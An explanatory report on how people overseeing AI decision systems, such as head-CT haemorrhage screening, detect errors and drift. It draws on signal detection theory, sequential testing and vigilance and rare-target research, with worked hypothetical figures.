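# How people who supervise AI decision systems detect early signs of failure, and how oversight should scale with autonomy

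## What it means to oversee an AI decision system

Human oversight of an AI system is the work, assigned to people, of monitoring the system and intervening to reduce harm. These systems diagnose, recommend or act. For example, they now read medical scans, score job applicants, predict aircraft paths and adjust insulin doses. All of them make mistakes, some so rare or faint that a competent person can look at the output and miss them. Organisations still rely on that person, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk. It is much less clear how well people notice the early signs that a system is failing, or whether their work should grow, shrink or change in kind as the system decides more on its own.

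### One scan and its overseer

A hospital might use AI to screen head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. For each scan, the software estimates the probability of a haemorrhage, highlights suspect regions and moves likely bleeds up the reading list. A radiologist looks at the images, accepts or overrides the software's finding, and signs the report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to explain what oversight consists of. The radiologist is the *overseer*, the person who monitors the system and intervenes. She is also its user, and one person may hold both roles. Her work counts as oversight because she has been given the duty, training and authority to do it. A colleague who happens to notice a mistake may save a patient, but the hospital can't rely on that happening.

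If the hospital scans 1,000 heads in a month and the AI is wrong on 50 of them, the *prevalence* of error is 5 per cent. Each of the 50 is a *case-level error*, a wrong output that somebody could catch by looking at that case. If the radiologist notices and stops 20 of them, her *catch rate* is 40 per cent. If she also rejects 15 of the 950 correct outputs, she has raised 15 *false alarms*. (The term covers only her mistakes. If the AI reports a bleed that is not there, that is a case-level error.) Her catch rate and her number of false alarms both depend on how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, known in detection theory as sensitivity, and on how much evidence she wants before she objects, known as the criterion.

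Now suppose the hospital buys a new scanner. The software learned from images taken by older machines, so it starts making errors on 100 scans a month instead of 50. This change in the error rate over time is called *drift*, and it can't be detected from any single scan.

### Layers of oversight, and what monitoring requires

The radiologist can hardly detect drift by reading one scan at a time, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, systemic oversight looks across many cases to prevent future harm, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In their head-scan example, the work is divided roughly as follows.

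| Layer | Who does it | What they watch | How often | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reporting radiologist | One output, set against the images, the patient's history and earlier scans | Continuously, during clinical work | Override the AI, look again, seek a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, near misses, processing times | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Recalibrate or retrain the model, restrict or suspend its use |
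| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event reports, signs of use outside the approved purpose | At periodic audits, and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

Each layer of oversight relies on information from the others. If a radiologist overrides the AI for twenty patients but doesn't record it, the overrides protect those patients, but the safety team has no record of them to examine for signs of failure.

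In this framework, monitoring at any layer has three preconditions. The cue must be *available*, meaning that the overseer can get the information in time. She must *detect* it, which a cluttered screen or an interruption can prevent. And she must *interpret* it correctly, giving it the right weight as evidence that something is wrong. Monitoring of the head-scan system can fail at each point. If a network fault stops images from reaching the AI server, a scan that the AI never received may look just like one it has cleared, however closely she looks. If the interface shows a warning, she may overlook it at the end of a long list. Or she may see that the AI disagrees with her and conclude that the mistake is her own.

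The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Training can't help overseers notice a cue that never appears on their screen, and improving the dashboard does little if they read it and draw the wrong conclusion. To intervene, overseers also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time they have.

The framework came out of a cross-disciplinary seminar in 2025 and was tried out by filling in a documentation template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and head-scan diagnosis. This paper exercise revealed real flaws, such as a hiring process in which two designated overseers could each have left the job to the other. But nobody measured whether a hospital or an employer that adopts the template catches more errors. The framework is useful for showing where to look for failure, but evidence on how often people fail has to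 come from elsewhere.

### Weak signals

Early signs of failure are often poor evidence when they first appear. They are usually called *weak signals*, a term from business strategy. Ansoff (1975) wrote *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* after the Arab oil embargo had surprised large companies. An earlier generation of surprised firms had blamed their lack of modern forecasting and planning systems, but most of the firms surprised by the oil crisis had such systems. Ansoff described knowledge of a coming threat as growing through five levels, from a bare sense that something may happen to an understanding of concrete outcomes. Signals are weak at the lower levels, when there is most time to respond.

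Safety researchers adopted the idea of weak signals. Macrae (2014), in *Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters*, observes that inquiries into failures of care, such as those at Mid Staffordshire in England, regularly list warnings that the people responsible for monitoring missed, misunderstood or discounted. By then people were using the term rather loosely. van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, reviewed 152 papers, mostly about how senior managers perceive change, and found 68 descriptions of a weak signal, the most common of which appeared five times. They propose that a signal is weak when it is far from what the perceiver already knows, which makes weakness depend partly on the observer. For example, an odd pattern of flags around harmless calcium deposits may baffle a trainee but be familiar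 to a specialist.

In oversight, a weak signal is an early sign of failure that is ambiguous, rare, or visible only when several cases are viewed together.

One kind of early sign is a faint cue in a single case. For example, an AI gives a brain scan a low probability of haemorrhage, but the scan shows a thin grey crescent along one edge of the brain that could be blood or an image artefact. The radiologist has everything she needs in front of her, so whether she catches the error depends on her eyesight, her knowledge and how hard she looks.

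The other is a pattern across cases, each of which may look unremarkable. In the new scanner example, a radiologist who sees 50 of the AI's outputs in a week would meet two or three wrong ones at the old error rate and about five at the doubled rate. Even if she catches every error, one week's count can't reliably show her that the rate has doubled, because if errors fall at random, the old rate would still produce five or more in about one week in ten. The change becomes clear only when someone pools the records of the month's 1,000 scans, where the comparison is 50 errors against 100, a gap that chance will almost never produce.

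Both forms fit van Veen and Ortt's definition, under which a signal can be detected in the environment or created during interpretation, when someone combines scattered pieces of information. *Weak Signals* (2014), a presentation from the European air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, emphasises scattered information that looks like background noise until someone connects it with other information.

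In *The life cycle of weak signals related to safety*, Brizon and Wybo (2009) describe detection as the first of four barriers that a weak signal in industry must pass. The others are interpretation, transmission and priority setting, and the last two are organisational. A radiologist may correctly suspect that the AI has got worse since the new scanner arrived, but tell nobody, or tell a manager who has more urgent problems. *From emergence to recoverability*, a theory of risk in health information technology, describes how hospital staff treat subtle degradation and intermittent errors as local nuisances and devise workarounds to keep care going. These workarounds make it less likely that anyone will escalate the problem.

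### How much the system decides alone

*Autonomy* is how much a system decides and does without a person's approval. The standard scale, from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea machines, has ten levels. At level one the human does everything. At level five the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level eight it informs the human only if asked, and at level ten it decides everything and ignores the human.

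A single number describes the head-scan system poorly. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed considering four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The hospital's software does much of the analysis and leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist, but it reorders the reading list without anyone's approval. The reordering affects safety because a bleed that the AI misses may wait at the bottom of the queue.

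The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), objects to the ten levels for a different reason, because they imply that more automation must mean less human control. He proposes plotting the two on separate axes and designing for a high degree of both. This is an attractive goal for designers, but powerful controls are little use to someone who has not noticed a problem, and whether people notice is an empirical question.

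Practitioners mostly describe oversight by whether a human is in, on, or out of the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines these terms most clearly. With a human *in the loop*, the system takes no action until a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts independently while a person receives status updates and can guide it. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial instructions. The radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis and at most on the loop for the order of the queue.

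Other publications use the same words differently. In *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a model classes a patient as ineligible for emergency care, and a nurse weighs its output against her own judgement and overrides it. The guide labels her "on the loop", though under the aerospace definitions she is in the loop if action on the patient's case waits for her decision. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts automated credit decisions as on-the-loop provided that humans can override them afterwards. A bank could meet that condition without anyone monitoring the system. The label is therefore a poor guide to how much monitoring takes place, and it is safer to ask whether the action waits for a person and, if not, who checks it and when.

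### What counts as success

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In a *handover*, the human takes over safely when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In *error detection*, the human identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the human intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that the pair does better than either would alone.

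That final comparison contains two separate tests. One is whether the team beats the AI alone, and the other is whether it does at least as well as the same human without AI. In the example of 1,000 scans, the AI alone gets 50 wrong and the radiologist alone gets 40 wrong. When they work together, she catches 20 of the AI's 50 errors, which leaves 30, and each false alarm adds one more.

| Correct outputs she rejects | Catch rate | Team's total errors | Better than the AI alone (50)? | No worse than her unaided (40)? |
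|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | 40% | 45 | Yes | No |
| 25 | 40% | 55 | No | No |

The team in the middle row does better than the software but worse than the radiologist the patients had before, so a vendor and a patient could reach opposite verdicts on the same month. The catch rate does not help settle the disagreement, because it is the same in all three rows. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so each percentage point of false alarms cancels nineteen points of catch rate.

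Totals can also mislead by combining different kinds of error. Suppose that 10 of the AI's 50 errors are missed bleeds and the other 40 are bleeds reported where there are none. If all 20 of the radiologist's catches come from the 40, even the team in the top row still misses all 10 bleeds. These figures are also of little use for judging handover, which would require knowing whether the radiologist notices when the software goes down and whether she can still read a full list without it.

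The comparison with the unaided human is also the hardest to maintain. Once every radiologist in a hospital reads with the AI, the hospital no longer measures how well they perform without it, and their skills may be changing.

### The scaling question

Many people who build and deploy AI decision systems expect human oversight to loosen as the systems become more autonomous. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews in which almost all practitioners described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system builds. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) argues that human control becomes more important as autonomy increases. Liu and Xu would set the human's role by risk: AI may decide routine matters, people must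 supervise it in moderately risky ones, and in high-risk work such as surgical robotics it may only support a human who makes the decisions. The interviews record expectations and Liu and Xu argue from principle, so neither source shows how many errors people would catch under either approach.

Part of the disagreement is about units. *Oversight effort* means the human time and resources spent on checking. For a hospital with 1,000 scans a month, reviewing every scan at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. A senior radiologist who audits one scan in twenty, at ten minutes each, needs a little over 8 hours. A safety officer who reviews the month's override and alert rates might need 3. If the number of scans rises tenfold, the first two figures also rise tenfold, but the third may barely change.

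Suppose the hospital then lets the software clear low-probability scans on its own, and the safety officer reviews the aggregate figures every week instead of every month. People now spend no time on the cleared scans, except those in the audit sample, and they review a smaller share of all cases. Whether oversight has grown or shrunk depends on whether one counts the review of individual cases or the monitoring of aggregates, and the two catch different failures. The officer may notice the new scanner's effect in the weekly figures within a month or so, but those figures will not reveal the grey crescent in a scan that nobody opened. Gaube and colleagues warn that aggregation can mask clinically meaningful errors. For systems made up of many interacting AI agents, they think real-time oversight may not be feasible and developers might have to build in limits before deployment.

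## The theory of detecting faint errors

An overseer who examines an AI output has to accept or reject it on imperfect evidence, which is the kind of decision that signal detection theory describes. The theory took shape in the early 1950s, and Green and Swets gave the classic account in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Its application to AI oversight is recent. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that oversight can't be effective unless people detect errors reliably, and they propose using the theory to work out what helps or hinders detection. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

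### Four outcomes, two quantities

The "signal" here is an error by the AI, and the overseer responds to it by rejecting the output. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is correct | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Two rates are enough to fill in the table. The hit rate is another name for the catch rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she rejects.

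The theory assumes that each output strikes the overseer as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but her impressions vary, so those of wrong and correct outputs form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, she can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. She objects whenever her suspicion passes a threshold, and the criterion, c, is the distance of that threshold from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means she wants more evidence before she objects, and a negative c means she objects readily.

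Nobody can observe the curves directly, but both quantities follow from the two rates if the curves are equally wide:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to compute these and related measures.

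An overseer who catches 80 per cent of errors and rejects 5 per cent of correct outputs has a d′ of 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49, and a c of −½ (0.842 − 1.645), or about 0.40. (All worked figures from here on are hypothetical.) Her manager then tells her to be more careful, and she starts to catch 95 per cent of errors. If her sensitivity has not changed, her false-alarm rate must have risen to 20 per cent and her c must have fallen to −0.40, which means she is quicker to object but no better at recognising errors.

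The three head-scan radiologists all had a catch rate of 40 per cent, but they rejected 5, 15 and 25 correct outputs. The same formulas give them sensitivities of about 2.30, 1.90 and 1.68 respectively.

### What moves each quantity

Langer, Baum and Schlicker group the influences on sensitivity and criterion by whether they come from the task, the system or the person. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use a similar division into technical design, individual factors and the working environment. The head-scan system offers hypothetical examples of each. A thin bleed brings the two curves closer together and lowers d′. An interface that puts last year's scan beside today's might raise it, as might practice on the software's typical mistakes. A vendor's claim of 99 per cent accuracy might leave d′ unchanged but raise c, because the radiologist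 would want stronger evidence before contradicting the software. Fear of blame for a missed bleed might lower c.

These are plausible guesses, but some influences work in unexpected ways. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the common worry that a detailed account of an AI's work makes an overseer gullible. The overseers were five large language models, not people, so the results are not direct evidence about human judgement, but the experiment shows what the theory adds to a plain accuracy score. Each model judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. The recommended restaurant either met all the user's criteria or violated exactly one, and when it violated one, a customer review on screen always revealed it. The researchers varied the account that came with the recommendation, from none to an eight-step narrative that claimed the criterion at issue had been verified.

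The models caught between 99.3 and 100 per cent of the flawed recommendations, whatever the account. But pooled across the models, each step towards a more elaborate account raised the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about 44 per cent. In the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent. The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models, while two Anthropic models showed little change. Chen and colleagues conclude that elaborate accounts shifted the models' criterion for rejecting a recommendation without impairing their ability to detect flaws.

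The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, because d′ is very hard to estimate when the hit rate is nearly perfect. If the most susceptible model started with a hit rate of 99.3 per cent, it would have needed to reach about 99.997 per cent for its sensitivity to stay constant while its false alarms rose as much as they did. Each model saw only 57 flawed recommendations in each condition, too few to reveal such a difference. In 98 per cent of the catches, the model named the criterion that the restaurant actually violated, which does support the conclusion. But the errors were easy to find for anyone who read the reviews, and faint errors might have given a different result.

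*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that two ways of presenting AI advice can lead to similar accuracy even though people apply different thresholds for accepting evidence. Designs that help people examine hypotheses left the threshold close to where it was without AI, while designs that simply recommend an answer did not. An organisation that measures only accuracy, or only how often staff agree with the AI, would miss a change in the threshold.

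### How much evidence to demand

An overseer can't choose her sensitivity at will, but she can choose her criterion, and the theory specifies the best choice. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate it from the probability of a signal, the detector's sensitivity and the values of the outcomes. If p is the prevalence of error and only mistakes carry a cost, the rule is:

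β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

c = ln β / d′

Here β is the strength of evidence at which objecting becomes worthwhile. If β is 99, the overseer should object only when what she sees is at least 99 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. β rises when errors are rarer and falls when misses do more harm. The second line converts β into a position on her scale of suspicion. When her sensitivity is lower, each impression is weaker evidence, so she must move the threshold further to reach the same strength of evidence.

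Suppose that 1 per cent of outputs are wrong and that a miss is as harmful as a false alarm. β is then 99, and for the overseer with a d′ of 2.49 the best criterion is 4.595 / 2.487, or about 1.85. At that setting she catches only about 27 per cent of errors and rejects about 0.1 per cent of correct outputs. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, β falls to 1 and the best criterion is 0. She then catches about 89 per cent of errors and rejects about 11 per cent of correct outputs. The table compares the results over 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm.

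| Criterion | Catch rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 9,900 |
| c = 1.85 | 27% | 73 | 10 | 83 | about 7,200 |
| c = 0.40 | 80% | 20 | 495 | 515 | about 2,500 |
| c = 0 | 89% | 11 | 1,058 | 1,069 | about 2,100 |

If a false alarm does as much harm as a missed error, the overseer who catches 80 per cent of errors makes the total harm five times what it would be with no overseer, because she stops 80 errors but raises 495 false alarms. The overseer who misses 73 of the 100 errors does best. A low catch rate can therefore be a competent person's right response to errors that are rare and no worse than false alarms, rather than a sign of inattention.

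In a hospital, a missed error and a false alarm seldom do equal harm, and the harm from a false alarm depends partly on what happens after someone objects. A false alarm that cancels an urgent treatment may do serious harm, while one that sends a scan to a colleague for a second look may take only five minutes of that colleague's time. An organisation that wants more errors caught can therefore make objections less disruptive. This changes the best criterion for objecting without requiring staff to try harder.

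Raising sensitivity also helps substantially. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong and misses and false alarms count equally, the best criterion for an overseer with a d′ of 3.5 catches about 67 per cent of the errors. With a d′ of 1, the best criterion catches about 2 errors in 100,000, which amounts to accepting everything. Under these conditions, individual review is not worthwhile for someone who can barely tell wrong outputs from right ones, whatever criterion they use.

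Inattention can also lower the catch rate. If the overseer who catches 80 per cent of errors starts approving half of the outputs without looking at them, her catch rate falls to 40 per cent and her false-alarm rate to 2.5 per cent. The formulas now give a d′ of 1.71 and a c of 1.11, so she appears less able to detect errors and more reluctant to flag them, though her eyesight and standards haven't changed. A manager would need other evidence, such as whether she opened the images, to find out what happened.

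The rule also assumes that people can set their criterion correctly. In laboratory tasks they tend to shift it in the right direction but not far enough, and experiments are needed to establish how they behave when errors are rare. It is also hard to measure an individual's performance from everyday work. If 1 per cent of outputs contain errors, an overseer who reviews 1,000 outputs will encounter about 10 errors. If she catches 8 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true catch rate is about 44 to 97 per cent.

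An overseer whose AI gives more than one kind of answer needs more than one criterion. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person who classifies cases with the help of an automated classifier, and shows that the person does best with two criteria, one for each classification. For example, the head-scan system might report a bleed in 140 scans, 40 of them wrongly, and clear 860, 10 of them wrongly. The odds that an output is correct are then 2.5 to 1 for a reported bleed and 85 to 1 for a cleared scan. If the radiologist has a d′ of 2.49, and accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best criterion for each output would let her catch about 81 per cent of the false reports but only 29 per cent of the missed bleeds. For the same criterion to be best for both, accepting a wrong clearance would have to be 34 times as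 bad as rejecting a correct one.

Some deference to a reliable system is therefore sound judgement, and an overseer who often accepts its decisions does not necessarily have automation bias. But the right amount of deference depends on the system's current error rate. If that rate rises and nobody tells her, she will keep using a criterion that suited the old rate.

### Detecting drift as cases accumulate

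To notice such a change, she has to ask whether recent outputs have been wrong too often, rather than whether this output is wrong. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test for this kind of question. An inspector updates a running tally after every case and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without fixing the number of cases in advance.

Suppose the head-scan system used to be wrong in 4 per cent of cases and the hospital wants to know whether the rate is now 10 per cent, accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 5 per cent risk of missing the rise. The inspector keeps a tally that starts at zero. Each wrong output adds ln(0.10 / 0.04), or 0.916, because errors are two and a half times as likely at the higher rate. Each correct output subtracts ln(0.96 / 0.90), or 0.065. The inspector concludes that the rate is 10 per cent if the tally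 reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, and that it is still 4 per cent if the tally falls to −2.94.

If the true rate is 10 per cent, the tally rises by an average of 0.034 per case. It has to rise by 2.65 on average, allowing for the 5 per cent of runs that end at the wrong boundary, so the test takes about 80 cases. This assumes the inspector recognises every error. If she recognises only 30 per cent, the apparent error rate is 3 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent before the change, and the test takes about 275 cases.

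False alarms slow the test further, because an inspector who only counts objections can't tell them apart from real catches. The next table adds a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and converts the number of cases into time for one radiologist who sees 50 outputs a week and for a hospital that pools the records of 1,000 scans a month.

| Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Cases needed, on average | One radiologist | Pooled hospital record |
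|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80 | Under 2 weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| 30% | 0% | 275 | 5 to 6 weeks | About 8 days |
| 80% | 5% | 220 | 4 to 5 weeks | About a week |
| 30% | 5% | 1,430 | 29 weeks | About 6 weeks |

Wald's approximation slightly understates the number of cases, and individual runs can take much longer than the average. The times also assume a radiologist who keeps an exact tally and knows which two rates to compare, which hardly anyone does during a shift.

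When errors are rarer, pooling records matters more, because even a diligent overseer may see too few cases on her own to detect a change in time. If the error rate rises from 0.4 to 1 per cent and the radiologist catches 30 per cent of errors with no false alarms, the test takes about 2,800 cases. At 50 cases a week she would need more than a year, by which time the developer may have updated the software, so that her records would cover more than one version. Twenty radiologists pooling their records at the same rate would need less than three weeks.

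A long run of good performance also makes drift harder to detect with Wald's test, which compares two fixed rates, whereas drift begins at an unknown moment. If an overseer keeps one tally through 500 cases at the old 4 per cent error rate, it will fall to about −12.7. After the rate rises to 10 per cent, the tally will take about 465 more cases to reach the upper boundary. The system's old successes offset its new failures, much as they do in the mind of a complacent overseer. The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the tally fall below zero.

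Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) show in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* that people can easily miss even severe drift. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds with the help of an AI whose accuracy fell from 90 to 60, 50 and then 0 per cent in successive blocks of ten. Afterwards, only 12.5 per cent reported noticing the decline, and 37.5 per cent did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Someone who recognised every error could use Wald's test to distinguish 90 per cent accuracy from 60 after only eight or nine cases, on average. The participants had to judge difficult sounds for themselves, so they had no reliable count of the AI's errors.

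Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions, with tools that track shifts in prevalence and in subgroups of patients. Tracking subgroups matters because pooling can also hide drift. If a new scanner produces a tenth of the hospital's images, and the AI's error rate on those images rises from 4 to 10 per cent, the overall rate rises only to 4.6 per cent. Even with every error recognised, the hospital would need about 5,900 scans to distinguish that from 4 per cent. With a separate tally for the new scanner, it would need about 80 of that scanner's images, which arrive within 800 scans overall. But somebody has to think of separating the records by scanner. A hospital that splits its data in every possible way will also get more false alarms, because each extra tally could cross the boundary by chance.

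### What the theory leaves out

All these calculations assume that the overseer knows what an error looks like. She learns how suspicious to be of an output from experience with correct and wrong ones, so a new kind of failure may not raise her suspicion. For example, a radiologist may be alert to missed bleeds and false reports, but not to the software attaching its finding to the wrong patient. Her measured d′ for familiar errors would not predict her chance of noticing that mistake. People who notice such problems often have to change their idea of what is going on, which is different from getting better at detecting a known signal.

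The theory also needs a correct answer for every case, since otherwise nobody can sort the overseer's responses into hits and false alarms. Even small flaws in these reference answers matter when errors are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of AI outputs are wrong, and that the reference answers misjudge 1 per cent of the wrong outputs and 1 per cent of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 99 real errors and 99 correct outputs will be recorded as errors. An overseer who makes no mistakes will flag only 99 of these 198, and so will appear to catch half of the errors.

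There may be no agreed answer for fairness. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept this and say that anyone who applies the theory to unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. The choice can reverse how a decision is scored. If a hiring system turns down an applicant and a recruiter overrides it, her decision may be a hit under a standard that requires equal selection rates across groups and a false alarm under one based only on qualifications. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, which makes it hard to test whether oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether an employer's overseer is bound by the developer's interpretation of fairness. They add that the accepted answer may change over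 time, so an override that counts as a mistake today might have been correct under an earlier standard.

The theory also takes d′ as given and does not explain where the evidence comes from. An overseer can often raise d′ by looking longer or opening an earlier scan, but the formulas above do not account for the time this takes, or for whether she has the authority and the means to act on what she detects.

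Finally, the same cue can mean different things in different circumstances. If a new scanner often produces grey crescents, a crescent on a head scan is more likely to be an artefact, and the radiologist's old sense of what looks suspicious may mislead her. For example, in half of the conditions in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the reviews had no labels showing which restaurant they described. The review text was the same with or without labels, but a complaint about prices is evidence against a recommendation only if it concerns the recommended restaurant. Without labels, the inability to match reviews to restaurants was a stated reason for about 60 per cent of the false alarms. Adding labels removed this reason and sharply reduced wrongful rejections, though some models still rejected correct recommendations.

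Pooled records have the same ambiguity. If overrides double in a month, the AI may have got worse, or a cautious new radiologist may have joined the department. To tell the difference, the hospital has to check a sample of the overridden cases against later scans or other independent evidence.

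## Experiments on people who watch reliable automation

Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for a tireless overseer who knows how often the system fails. Psychologists have studied for almost eighty years how real people fall short of that ideal, mostly using radar displays, luggage screening and simulated cockpits rather than AI. In these experiments, the researcher decides when the machine fails and knows the right answer to every case, so hits and misses are easy to count. Researchers can also randomly assign people to different conditions to establish what causes the misses.

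### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed the Clock Test. In the test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, a pointer moved around a blank white face by the same distance every second, except that 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and people had to report the skips. About 1 per cent of the movements were skips, which is about the same prevalence as in many of the examples of rare AI errors above.

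In Mackworth's 1948 results, detection dropped after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, puts the initial drop at about 10 per cent. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Across many later experiments, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

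Mackworth also tried several remedies. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Some people waited for a telephone message during the session, and their detection improved sharply when it came and urged them to try harder. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, since *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, notes that simply urging people to be attentive had no effect. Warning people that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should expect more signals then, didn't help either.

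People may miss more signals as time passes for at least three reasons, which call for different responses. Their sensitivity may fall, so that they find it harder to tell skips from normal movements. Their criterion may rise, because they learn how rare the signals are and want more evidence before they report one. Or their attention may lapse at times, because they look away or start thinking about something else.

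Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people detect fewer signals as a session goes on. That year, two teams applied signal detection theory to the problem. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a shift in criterion, meaning that people became less willing to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found a loss of sensitivity, meaning that people became worse at telling signals from non-signals. In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2 to 36 per cent. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall during the session, but sensitivity did not change. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the decline in detection is often a shift in criterion, and that true losses of sensitivity occur mainly in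 very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals that arrive quickly.

The 2025 review questions even these losses. In many of the experiments, people made very few false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate. A person who stops paying attention for a while also reports nothing during that time, so both hits and false alarms fall. In the formulas, this looks like a higher criterion and lower sensitivity, as it did for the hypothetical overseer who approved half of the outputs without opening them.

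The right remedy for an organisation depends on the explanation. If the criterion has shifted, managers can change the consequences of a false alarm or tell people how many errors to expect. If attention has lapsed, the people monitoring need shorter shifts or a different kind of work.

The decrement also varies with the task. When people had to watch for signals from as many as 36 sources at once, several experiments found little or no decline over several hours, but the observers missed many signals throughout. A catch rate that stays steady over a shift may therefore still be low. In another experiment, watching three displays instead of one made the decline appear almost immediately. People also detect fewer signals when the harmless events between them come faster, even if the signals make up the same share of all events. This suggests that doubling the number of AI outputs each person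 reviews per hour may lower the share of errors they catch, besides tiring them sooner.

### Rare errors

Targets appear in at least half the trials of most laboratory search experiments, but they are far rarer when people screen for tumours or check luggage for weapons. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. They found that people missed the same kind of target much more often when it was rare, which is called the *rare-target effect* or low-prevalence effect.

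People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed quadrupled when the prevalence fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Wolfe told elEconomista about another experiment, in which 13 volunteers looked for guns and knives in bags. They missed about 7 per cent of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 30 per cent when only 2 per cent did.

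Testing an overseer on a set of outputs with plenty of errors can overestimate the share she would catch on the job. If she behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, she would catch 93 per cent of the errors in a test where half the outputs were wrong, but 70 per cent in a job where 2 per cent were. A test that matched the job's error rate would need 2,500 outputs to include 50 errors, compared with 100 outputs if half were wrong.

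People may also be more likely to miss a particular kind of error when it is rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed results from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found those items only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. Each tenfold increase in an item's frequency raised detection by a similar amount. An overseer who catches most of an AI's ordinary errors could therefore have a very poor chance of catching an unfamiliar one, and such errors would be too few to lower her overall catch rate much.

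Part of the effect is reasonable, because people should object less readily when errors are rarer, as the theory of the best criterion implies. In some simple tasks, the effect also arises partly because people get used to answering "no target" and press the button before they have finished looking. Letting them correct their last answer can then remove the effect. But in searches of realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves.

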